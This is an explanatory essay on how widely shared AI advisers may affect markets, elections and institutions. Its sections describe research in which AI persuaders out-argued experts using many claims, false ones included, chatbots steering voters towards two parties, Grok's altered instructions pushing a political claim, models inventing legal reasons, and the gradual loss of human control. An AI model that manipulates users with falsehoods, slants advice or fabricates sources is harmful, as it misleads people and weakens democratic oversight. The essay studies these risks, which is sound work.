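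People who hold the same fund for ten years put little pressure on its price, but prices move when people trade at the same time. To compare trading with and without a chatbot, Xiaoxue He used 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours and lasted 101 minutes on average. The study covered 2,340 shares popular with private investors and compared each five-minute period during an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days.

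During ChatGPT outages, private investors made 6.3% fewer trades, and their trading volume fell by 5.6%. Trading did not drop significantly when the study treated the day before each outage as the outage. Some investors evidently consult ChatGPT shortly before they trade.

Share prices were also 9% less volatile during ChatGPT outages, and trades moved prices 15% less. Company-specific volatility fell by 12.1% and market-wide volatility by 27.5%. Shares moved together less, and the strongest common pattern in their returns explained 11.4% of the variation, compared with 17.0% at other times. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes private investors' beliefs more alike, so mistakes that used to cancel out now push many prices in the same direction.

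The evidence that investors traded alike is weaker. The most direct measure is order imbalance, which is purchases minus sales, divided by all trades. With 60 purchases and 40 sales, it is 0.2. If ChatGPT makes people herd, orders should be less one-sided during ChatGPT outages. They were instead estimated to be more one-sided, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The imbalance between buys and sells fluctuated more during outages, which the study interprets as evidence that ChatGPT normally keeps people's trades aligned. Part of the increase could reflect the smaller number of trades. An average five-minute period had about 65 retail trades. If each were independently as likely to be a buy as a sell, the imbalance would have a standard deviation of about 0.124. With 6.3% fewer trades, this would rise to about 0.128 without any change in how investors influence each other.

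The evidence on beliefs is indirect too. The study used unusually high turnover as its measure of disagreement, on the theory that people trade more when they disagree, and found that this turnover rose during outages. But an earlier outage study, described by Singapore Management University, found that trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average. Both results could be right, since the studies differ in their samples and adjustments, but higher turnover is hard to read as a simple sign of disagreement.

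If prices overshoot, they should later reverse. When ChatGPT was available, prices fell in the few minutes after heavy selling by private investors and recovered three to five days later. The recovery was weaker during ChatGPT outages, which is consistent with ChatGPT encouraging overreaction, although the difference at three days was only marginally significant.

Purchases showed a different pattern. When ChatGPT was available, prices did not fall back after heavy buying. During outages, returns three days after heavy buying were significantly worse, which suggests that ChatGPT may help people choose what to buy. The study gives more weight to sales because private investors can usually sell only what they own and so may think harder about selling. That is reasonable, but the results for purchases still point towards better decisions with ChatGPT.

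The size of the market-wide effect is also puzzling, because a drop of about 6% in private investors' trades seems small beside a 27.5% drop in market-wide volatility. The 1.6 million observations come from only 21 outages, and all shares are exposed to the same market news during each one, so a few outages that fell on quiet afternoons could have a large influence on the result. The study's main finding on trading activity held when days of major economic announcements were excluded, but ordinary news can move markets as well.

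Professional investors also lose access to ChatGPT during an outage. If some of them use it to interpret news, prices will respond less to that news during the outage, and volatility will fall. Xiaoxue He acknowledges that Cheng and colleagues (2025) used outages to show that ChatGPT helps people trade on better information. Lower volatility during an outage could therefore result from less herding, less-informed trading or both.

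Baldinger could follow people from a question to a trade, but the outage study had no prompts, answers or individual accounts, so it can't show that the people who asked ChatGPT were the ones trading alike. The evidence that chatbots can improve one person's portfolio is therefore stronger than the evidence that they destabilise a market. A better test of herding would combine both kinds of data to check whether people who got similar answers then placed orders on the same side within minutes of each other.

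Some effects of AI on trading can't show up in an outage. In *AIDA*, Wenbin Wu (2026) studied automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new trading programs and their trades. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, about a third fewer traders released new programs, but programs already running traded as usual. Traders in this market apparently use AI to write their programs but don't need it to carry out each trade. If many of them used the same model to write similar programs, those programs would keep trading alike while the model was down.

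### When answers follow the market

Studies of outages also miss slower changes in how people invest. Earnings calls, in which company executives discuss results with analysts, are a good place to look for these changes because a transcript averages about 7,000 words and few private investors have time to read it. WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) compares the tone of 19 years of calls, as scored by ChatGPT, with trades by private investors and professional short sellers. Since ChatGPT's release, private investors' trades around the calls have looked more like those of professionals.

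Trades can become more alike in this way because investors are better informed, or because many of them act on the same misreading of a call. Comparing trading before and after ChatGPT's launch can't distinguish between these explanations, and private investors' habits may also have changed for other reasons.

It can also be hard to tell whether the AI is leading investors or following them. HEC Paris describes a study of more than 1.7 million questions about shares that people asked a large Chinese AI platform. Xiaoxue He reports that the average tone of the answers moved with the same day's share prices. Fan Wu, a co-author of the study, told CUHK Business School that the AI echoes existing market sentiment and does not influence trading independently. But Wu added that if users trust the answers and act on them, their collective interest could push prices up. The AI would then have more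 positive sentiment to echo in later answers.

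## Could shared advisers shift elections and public opinion?

When too many investors follow the same tip, the share price should later fall back, but an election result stands for years. If a shared adviser moved enough votes on election day, the effects could last long after people had forgotten its advice.

A shared adviser could push opinion in one direction, which could change who wins a close race. It could also make people's views more alike, which may leave the winner unchanged. Discussions of AI and elections often confuse these two effects.

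Suppose two parties each have half the vote. If 30% of voters consult an adviser and 5% of those switch from party A to party B, B gains 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5% of all votes. A loses the same amount, so the margin changes by three points and B wins by 51.5% to 48.5%. Only the net movement matters, so if another 4% of the people who consulted the adviser had switched from B to A, the margin would have changed by just 0.6 points.

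We can compare a push with a narrowing by placing voters on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and supposing that everyone below 0 votes for the left-wing party.

| What happens to views | Who changes their vote | Spread of views |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves one point to the right | Voters between −1 and 0 | Unchanged |
| Everyone moves halfway to 0 | Nobody | Halved |
| Everyone moves halfway to 1 | Voters between −1 and 0 | Halved |

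The election result is the same in the first and third rows, although views have become more alike only in the third. We therefore can't tell from vote counts whether an adviser has narrowed opinion. Evidence of narrowing also doesn't show which party gains. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot brought the views of people with opposite leanings closer together, but a campaign manager would also need to know what position those views moved toward.

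### What people ask about politics

Any effect on elections or public opinion depends on how many people ask AI political questions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three public collections. About 3.9% were political, under a broad definition that included courts, taxes and public services.

Most of these users wanted practical help. Of their political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing and 11.8% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued a point. In the largest collection, elections and voting made up 4.8% of political conversations, or about one in 630 conversations overall.

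That figure is a poor guide to how many voters ask for advice, because someone could have hundreds of conversations a year and ask about voting in only one. The collections also don't represent all users. Political content appeared in 18.7% of the conversations that people chose to share by public link, compared with 3.3% and 3.9% in the other two collections.

In surveys, fairly few people report using chatbots for news or political information. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) that 5% of Dutch people use them for news, rising to 11% of those aged 18 to 34. Zu cites a 2025 American survey in which only a small minority used them for either purpose. People can ask a chatbot how to vote without getting their news from it, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many voters would consult one. In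 the opening example, the adviser would shift the margin by half a point if 5% of voters consulted it instead of 30%.

### Chatbots as voting guides

A week before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the authority published a test of voting advice from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. It used statements from two established online voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build profiles of voters whose views matched a particular party. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament. The authority asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile.

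Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported in *AP warns* (2025) that the chatbots tested gave one of two choices first in more than 56% of cases: Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom (PVV), on the right, or the alliance of the Green Left and Labour parties, on the left. With one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. The test covered at least 11 parties equally, so a chatbot that matched every profile to the correct party would have put those two first no more than about 18% of the time.

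The authority calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect". The chatbots sent most left-wing profiles to the Green Left and Labour alliance and most right-wing profiles to the PVV, and they almost never recommended parties in the centre. The Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB hardly ever came first, even for profiles that matched them exactly.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that language models predict likely words, so they may default to a prominent party on the user's side of the spectrum as a safe choice. Prominence can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, though it is a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage.

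Advice like this narrows the choice of parties without making voters more moderate. If all left-wing voters moved to one left-wing party and all right-wing voters to one right-wing party, the balance between left and right could stay the same while the smaller parties and the centre lost seats.

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a similar test around Denmark's 2026 election. Researchers created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a political questionnaire. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

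When the Danish researchers had the models answer political questions, all the models landed in the centre or to the left of it. That doesn't explain why they recommended the Liberal Alliance so often, so a model's own political leaning is a poor guide to which parties will gain from its advice. The pattern in one country also may not hold in another, since centre parties did badly in the Dutch test but the centrist Moderates did well in the Danish one.

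Both tests measured the advice, not its effect on real voters. Suppose a centre party has 10% of the vote, a fifth of its supporters ask a chatbot that never recommends it, and one in ten of those people switches. The party loses 0.2% of all votes, which is less than a third of a seat in the 150-seat Dutch lower house. If half of them switched, it would lose 1% of all votes, or about one and a half seats. The share who switch could well be high, since voters who have already decided have little reason to consult a chatbot.

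StemWijzer and Kieskompas are also shared advisers in a sense, because they apply one method to all their users. But voters, researchers and journalists can check how these guides match answers to parties. Some newer chatbots try to combine this transparency with the convenience of conversation. Wahl.Chat, launched before Germany's February 2025 election, answers from party manifestos and tells users when a manifesto doesn't cover their question.

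Conventional guides also need someone to collect every party's positions in advance. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes how to relax that requirement by having general-purpose models search the web, with prompt instructions to limit errors and bias. Such instructions may not be enough, since the Dutch authority found that AI companies' measures to stop their chatbots giving voting advice often failed.

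### AI against expert persuaders

Besides recommending a party, a chatbot can change what voters think about an issue, and earlier research found that it can shift their preferences between candidates. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than expert humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

Online survey participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and the best could win up to £1,000.

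| Persuader | Average shift, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't significantly improve their results. Limiting the AI's speed and message length made a much larger difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and made it wait as long as a person would, it did no better than the coached debaters.

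Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mainly by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who heard more false ones were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. This matters more when many people share an adviser, because one model could repeat the same false claim in a million conversations.

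In these experiments, researchers told the AI to argue for a particular position. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a policy usually gets a more balanced answer, so the results show what AI can do when told to persuade, and probably overstate the effect of everyday use.

Campaigns also have methods other than text conversation. In an experiment on three policy issues, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. A newer model might do better than that now-old one, but a video can reach people who would not agree to a 14-minute discussion.

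AI can also persuade people to act. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects in two studies with 14,779 British adults, who could sign real petitions under their own names or give money to a cause.

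### From a paid experiment to the ballot box

Someone who moves from 20 to 33 on an agreement scale still disagrees with the policy, so a 13-point shift in agreement doesn't imply a 13-point swing in votes. But some people did change sides. Among those who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Even they might vote as before, because a voter can change their mind about one policy and stay loyal to a party for other reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, so a large change in opinion may not change what people do.

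The effect also fades. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If switched votes faded at the same rate as the AI's effect, the three-point change in the opening example would shrink to about 0.4 points. But the effect of a conversation on the eve of the election would have little time to fade, and weekly conversations with a chatbot could renew it.

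The researchers also paid people to stay in the conversation. Outside the study, people can leave if they dislike what a chatbot tells them, and those who keep arguing may be the ones who enjoy it.

People may also discount advice they consider partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried over three rounds to talk people out of an economic misconception, and was less successful when they saw it as politically biased. Knowing that a machine wrote the message seems to matter less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A chatbot with a reputation for neutrality could therefore influence more people than one that openly took sides, whether or not its owner wanted it to.

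Opposing advisers can cancel each other out. In the opening example, everyone who consulted AI used an adviser that favoured party B. The table shows what happens if some of them instead use one that favours A, and each adviser moves 5% of its users.

| Voters using the adviser that favours B | Voters using the adviser that favours A | B's gain in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 3 points |
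| 24% | 6% | 1.8 points |
| 15% | 15% | 0 |

In the last row, 1.5% of voters still change their vote, but the changes offset each other. Two equally persuasive advisers that favour opposite sides don't fully offset each other if one has four times as many users, and by OpenAI's figures ChatGPT is far more popular than any rival. Competing chatbots also don't necessarily take opposite sides, since all four in the Dutch test tended to favour the same two parties.

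Chatbots could change public opinion even if their effects on an election result cancelled out. If left-wing voters chose a left-wing chatbot and right-wing voters chose a right-wing one, each group might become more certain of its views. The two sides could then move further apart while the margin stayed the same.

### One set of values for everyone

Some critics worry about a narrowing of opinion even when it doesn't change who wins an election. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that training a model to pursue one moral goal is itself a moral commitment, even if the goal is as appealing as long-term well-being. Such a model might urge everyone to give up meat or private cars, and millions of people could take on its values without having chosen them. The essay adds that two people who disagree can each move towards the other's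 view, but in a conversation with a chatbot, mostly the user moves.

Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to ban cars from the centre, and a shared adviser persuades the other 40%. The ban would have passed anyway. But if it later makes life difficult for people who can't walk far, the town may take longer to notice and change course because nobody has been arguing against the ban.

The argument that AI could make people's moral views more alike is stronger than the evidence for it. The essay relies on studies showing that AI makes creative work more alike, which doesn't establish the same effect on moral views. People also shared moral teachers before AI, including churches, schools and newspapers. A chatbot can describe several moral positions and leave the choice to the user, although someone has to decide which positions it includes.

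Zu's finding that most political requests are practical is only partly reassuring, because practical advice can also convey values. A chatbot's meal plan for a family will either include meat or leave it out, even if nobody has asked about animal welfare.

### Deliberation with thousands of people

AI could also help people with different values talk to each other. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using it to support deliberation, in which citizens exchange reasons before they decide. Citizens' assemblies do this well but usually have only 50 to 200 members, because they need trained facilitators, a venue and money to pay participants. Public consultations can take comments from thousands of people, who rarely respond to each other.

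Enríquez and colleagues propose that AI take on three of the facilitators' jobs:

- Asking people to reflect when they first meet a contentious topic.
- Grouping and summarising thousands of contributions, as the online platform Pol.is already does with people's opinions.
- Moderating the discussion, for example by flagging abuse and stopping a few people from dominating it.

Each extra participant would then need a little computing power and almost no staff time. This kind of AI would advise participants only on how to discuss a question, and they would still reach their own conclusions.

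A trial by Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, suggests that AI advice can improve political discussion without pushing opinion in one direction or narrowing it. In divisive online political conversations, one participant had an AI assistant that suggested messages, which they could accept, change or ignore. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views. Participants' policy positions didn't change.

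Summaries carry more risk, because everyone in the discussion may rely on the same one. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that minority views are often underrepresented in both training data and model-written summaries. If 400 of 10,000 residents raise a problem and the summary leaves it out, the other 9,600 will miss it, however carefully they read. Human facilitators also leave things out, but several working separately would probably not all omit the same point.

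Participants in a deliberation may count comments copied from one chatbot as independent opinions. Enríquez and colleagues list this tendency, known as *correlation neglect*, among the obstacles to good deliberation.

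## How could an institution be captured through the advice its members take?

Changing an election with a chatbot would require persuading thousands of voters, but a planning committee might have only nine members, and its decisions bind the whole town. If four members ask the same chatbot about every application, whoever controls the chatbot's answers has some say in what gets built. Political scientists would want to know much more before calling this capture.

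### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that an industry has captured regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly steers it away from the public interest and towards its own. They add that other interests, such as labour unions, can do the same, so the definition could also cover an AI company or anyone else who gains from a particular piece of advice. Someone who alleges capture should be able to show three things:

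1. What the public interest is in this case, stated clearly enough that others could show the claim to be wrong.
2. That policy moved away from it and towards the special interest.
3. That the special interest acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The first is difficult because people disagree about what is good for the public. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using as the standard the laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. For the planning committee, the town's adopted plan could serve the same purpose.

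Many accusations of capture rest on weak evidence. In 1892, Richard Olney, an American corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways, because the regulator would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted. An industry's profiting from a rule doesn't prove capture either, since good rules can also be profitable for the companies they cover.

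Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, the special interest makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced.

### Four routes through an adviser

Suppose a large building firm wants more of its estates approved, and some committee members consult a chatbot.

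| Route | What happens | Can it meet the strict definition? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner shapes the adviser | The chatbot's owner invests in the building firm and adjusts the answers in its favour | Yes |
| Outsiders influence what it reads | The firm fills the web with articles praising its estates, so that the chatbot will find them | Yes |
| Officials defer | Members stop reading applications and vote as the chatbot recommends | Not alone |
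| Decisions drift | The chatbot happens to favour large estates, and nobody notices | No |

The first two routes count as capture only if the committee's decisions change. Deference involves no special interest, but it makes both of those routes far more effective. Drift does not count because Carpenter and Moss exclude benefits that come from mistakes, coincidence or a bureaucracy's own wandering. Deference and drift both count in the broader sense of capture, where an institution comes to serve a source of advice, though the town gets the same estates under either definition.

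In a case between the first route and the last, the chatbot's owner might discover that its answers happen to favour the firm and do nothing about it. Carpenter and Moss require an active push, so silence would not count as capture, but lobbying the town to keep the chatbot probably would.

### A committee of nine

Suppose the nine members vote on questions with a right answer, and each member gets 20% of them wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time.

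Now suppose four members always vote as one adviser recommends, and the adviser is also wrong 20% of the time. When it is wrong, the committee already has four wrong votes and needs only one more from the other five members. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. When the adviser is right, the other five would all have to err, which happens only 0.03% of the time. The majority is therefore wrong

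0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.0003 = 0.13,

or 13% of the time, although no single member has become less accurate.

| Members who follow the adviser | Majority wrong if the adviser errs 20% of the time | Majority wrong if the adviser always recommends the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 3% | 15% |
| 3 | 7% | 34% |
| 4 | 13% | 67% |
| 5 to 9 | 20% | 100% |

Once five of the nine members follow the adviser, it decides every vote, so adding the other four changes nothing. Four followers are enough to cause most of the loss in accuracy. With four, the adviser's error rate would have to fall below 2.9% before the committee did as well as nine independent members.

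The last column shows what an adviser's owner could do on purpose. If the owner wanted the committee to approve a building that the town's plan forbids, an adviser with four followers would get it approved two times in three. An owner who did this on one question in 50 would raise the adviser's overall error rate only from 20% to 21.6%, and the committee would struggle to notice the increase.

Real members' mistakes are never fully independent, so 2% is too low a starting point. The followers in the table also obey every time, whereas a real member might not after hearing a good objection in the meeting.

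### Shareholder votes

The closest large precedent is proxy advice in company elections. Shareholders vote every year on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies can't study every ballot, so it usually pays a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote and can also submit the votes. Proxy advisers have traditionally relied on human analysts, but like a popular chatbot, they advise many decision-makers at once. Shu estimates in *The proxy advisory industry* that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) held 48% of the market in 2021 and Glass Lewis 42%, measured by the assets of the funds they advised.

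Researchers disagree about how many votes follow the advice. Choi, Fisch and Kahan, in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, estimate that an ISS recommendation moves 6% to 10% of votes, after accounting for facts about the company that investors would have cared about anyway. Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, found that a negative recommendation reduced support in votes on executive pay by 25 percentage points in 2010 and 2011. They compared companies just above and just below a cutoff in ISS's guidelines that affected which companies got a negative recommendation. Such companies are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in their votes most likely comes from the advice.

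Shu compared how proxy advisers' clients and other investors voted on the same proposal. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than non-clients to vote against that director. For Glass Lewis, the difference was 13 points.

Malenko and Shen's estimate is probably the most reliable, because the cutoff rules out most other explanations, but it covers only one kind of vote over two years. A 25-point drop in support changes the result only if support would otherwise have been between 50% and 75%.

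The advice matters far more to institutions than to private investors. Larcker and Tayan (2024) cite research in which opposition from ISS was associated with a 51-point difference in support among institutions but only a 2-point difference among private investors. According to ECGI's *Can AI be an unbiased proxy advisor*, about a quarter of mutual funds leave their votes entirely to ISS. *Proxy advisors and market power*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of proxy advisers, reports that funds voting in lockstep with them held more than $5 trillion in 2020.

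### Did the clients already agree?

Defenders of the proxy advice industry argue that critics overstate its influence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proxy Advisor Regulation*. A fund may follow its adviser because it chose one that shares its views, or because it told the adviser its views.

A fund can look passive on the day of a vote because it made its decision months earlier, when it set its voting policy. A fund that wants companies to disclose more about their emissions, for example, can write this into its policy once, and its adviser then applies it to every ballot. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) used Glass Lewis's records and found that about 80% of funds had a custom policy. Custom recommendations differed from the standard ones on more than 20% of ballots. Even when these funds let the system submit their votes automatically, they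 departed from the standard advice on up to half of some environmental, social and governance proposals.

Clients also influence their advisers. Shu found that advisers were more likely to change a recommendation after many investors had disagreed with it. In October 2025, Glass Lewis announced that it would stop issuing standard recommendations and offer only customised advice.

But prior agreement can't explain everything, because investors who merely shared ISS's general outlook would have little reason to change their votes at the exact cutoff in its guidelines. Shu also found that, among funds that bought advice from both firms, those that voted through ISS's computer system agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those that used Glass Lewis's system agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Funds choose their voting system, so preference may partly explain this, but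 many seem to accept the votes already shown on their screen.

Whether this is capture depends on whose interests the advice serves, and critics disagree about that. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) describes recommendations as apparently slanted towards socially responsible investors, a fairly narrow group. Other critics worry that the advice favours company managers, because both firms sell consulting services to companies whose ballots they assess.

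Choonsik Lee and Matthew Souther, who wrote the ECGI article, tested the second suspicion with a language model, which had no clients. They gave Llama 3.3 the guidelines that ISS publishes, along with the arguments for and against more than 5,000 shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021. The model's recommendations matched those of ISS about 74% of the time. Cases in which the model supported a proposal and ISS opposed it were significantly more common at companies that had hired a governance consultant. Managers nearly always oppose such proposals, so this pattern favours them. Lee and Souther do not claim that anyone bought a recommendation. The consultants may have supplied useful information, and some may have no connection to ISS.

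The study comes close to showing the second element of capture, a shift towards a particular interest. It doesn't show the third, because nobody can see what the consultants did. ISS's rules have also become harder to check. The share of applicable guidelines that require analysts to decide case by case rose from under 15% in 2010 to nearly 45% in 2021.

AI is now entering this market directly. Fortune (2026) reported that JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, dropped both advisers in January 2026 in favour of its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), the platform will analyse more than 3,000 company meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. JPMorgan now shares its adviser with fewer other investors, but its portfolio managers all get their recommendations from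 one system.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Clients pay for the advice they get on shareholder votes, but before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies took their fees from the companies whose bonds they graded. Investors and regulators treated the top grade, AAA, as a sign of safety.

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to more than half of the structured securities (bonds backed by pools of loans such as mortgages) that it rated. In 2007 and 2008 it downgraded 36,346 slices of these securities, nearly a third of which had been AAA. Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs* quotes Mary Schapiro, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, telling the official inquiry into the financial crisis that many regulators, including her own agency, had mistakenly assumed AAA securities would stay easy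 to sell.

That is deference on a very large scale, but there is also evidence of deliberate action. The Los Angeles Times' *Credit firms rated mortgage-related securities high despite knowing flaws* describes documents from a 2008 congressional hearing. They showed that staff at the rating agencies often knew about problems with the ratings, and that pressure from the sellers of securities led to inflated grades. Sellers who could influence the grades a regulator relied on didn't need to lobby the regulator.

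This is closer to the strict definition than anything in shareholder voting, but it is unclear how much of the failure the pressure caused. The ratings held up as long as house prices rose, and an honest analyst who expected prices to keep rising could have made some of the same mistakes.

### Officials who ask a chatbot

Some senior officials say openly that they consult AI. In 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. In a 2024 insurance case, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping, and published the exchange in a separate opinion. The court decided the case on other grounds. These examples don't show how common such use is or how often it changes a decision.

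Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested the advice itself. They took 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked six models to write the official explanation for each, running every combination five times. Another language model scored the results out of 5 by comparing them with the real explanations.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged between 4.63 and 4.64, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. All the models did best on routine changes, such as putting European Union directives into national law. They did worst where the reasons were local and political, as with a proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution, and in those cases they gave plausible but baseless reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to find the right kinds of argument but support them with invented article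 numbers or wrong dates, which a busy legislator could easily miss.

The scores should be treated with some caution, because the model that assigned them never gave less than 3 and tended to prefer longer answers, and 15 proposals is a small sample. Matching the official explanation is also an odd measure of good advice. The explanation is meant to justify the proposal, so a chatbot that reproduced it perfectly would give an opposition legislator little help.

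Lucau and Voicu conclude that gaps in a model's knowledge of local context are a bigger risk to legislators than a fixed political bias. Such gaps would normally lead to drift, since nobody plans them. They could still affect a whole parliament, because strong and weak models mostly did badly on the same proposals, so switching chatbots would often not help. But no legislators took part in the test, so it can't show how many would have accepted the reasons the models invented.

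### What an adviser's owner can change

An owner can influence a chatbot's advice most directly by rewriting its instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. This one edit changed what a very large number of people read. Users noticed within hours because the edit was so clumsy, but an owner who slanted only a few answers about planning law might never be caught.

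More often, an owner's values reach an institution as part of a product it buys. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out that developers write rules for what their models may say, which topics they avoid and which values they follow. A government that buys a model gets those rules too. It can often adjust them, but the defaults matter most where it lacks the staff or authority to do so. Most funds in Hu and colleagues' study had thought it worthwhile to write their own voting policy, but a small ministry with one part-time technician may not be able to adjust a model's rules in the same way.

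Developers write these rules on purpose, but usually for all their customers rather than to steer one government. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that the problem arises even when the model behaves as its developer intended. By the strict definition, this is closer to drift than to capture. It would become capture if, for instance, a developer wrote the rules so that its model's advice discouraged officials from regulating AI companies, and the officials followed it.

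An owner can also limit what advisers and agents can do without changing their answers. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, studied four older technologies that promised to act for their users, including ad blockers, which are simple agents. In 2019, Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions that restricted how ad blockers could work without banning any of them, though developers dispute how much blocking power they lost. Google sells a lot of advertising, so it had an obvious interest in the result. It gave security and speed as its reasons, and these may well have been sincere, but outsiders can see only a company's interests and actions in a case like this, not its intent.

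Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern forming around AI agents. Many agents now connect to other software through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, which is still new enough to change. Platform companies sit on the board that governs it, while organisations representing users have no formal standing.

### Gradual disempowerment

Capture in the strict sense requires someone to carry it out, but some researchers worry more that people could lose control of their institutions without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI seizes power. States and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces what people contribute, institutions will have less reason to respond to people.

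Taking advice could be an early stage of capture. A housing office might start by asking an AI adviser for a second opinion on difficult cases, and later have it draft every decision for staff to sign. If the office didn't replace experienced assessors when they retired, eventually nobody there would be able to tell a good draft from a bad one. Each step would save money, and nobody would have decided to hand over control.

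Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the process to politics in oil states. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of broad taxation tend to be less accountable because they need less cooperation from their citizens. In the past, people who lost one kind of power could often fall back on another, for example by striking when politicians ignored them. AI could weaken people's economic, political, military and cultural influence at the same time, leaving them less to fall back on.

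The opposing argument is that competition, law and professional norms would stop the process long before it was complete. Proxy advice partly supports this. Large clients demanded tailored recommendations and got them, and JPMorgan stopped using proxy advisers altogether. Advisers can also have legal duties. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) reports that the US Department of Labor said in April 2026 that proxy advisers whose advice reaches certain workplace benefit plans may owe those plans duties of prudence and loyalty. Professional norms also apply to judges, who are expected to give reasons for their decisions, and Newsom published his questions to ChatGPT so that anyone could criticise them.

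Each of these defences can fail. Three large agencies rated mortgage securities before 2008, but the sellers paid for the ratings, so each agency had reason to compete by rating generously. Competition protects the people who rely on advice only if the adviser needs their business.

Laws meant to prevent biased advice can themselves favor one side. Several American states passed statutes that require extra disclosure when a proxy adviser recommends voting against a company's management, but not when it sides with management. Courts have temporarily blocked the statutes in Texas, Kansas, Indiana and Oklahoma, after the advisers argued that the laws violate free speech. Had they taken effect, they would have discouraged advisers from opposing management.

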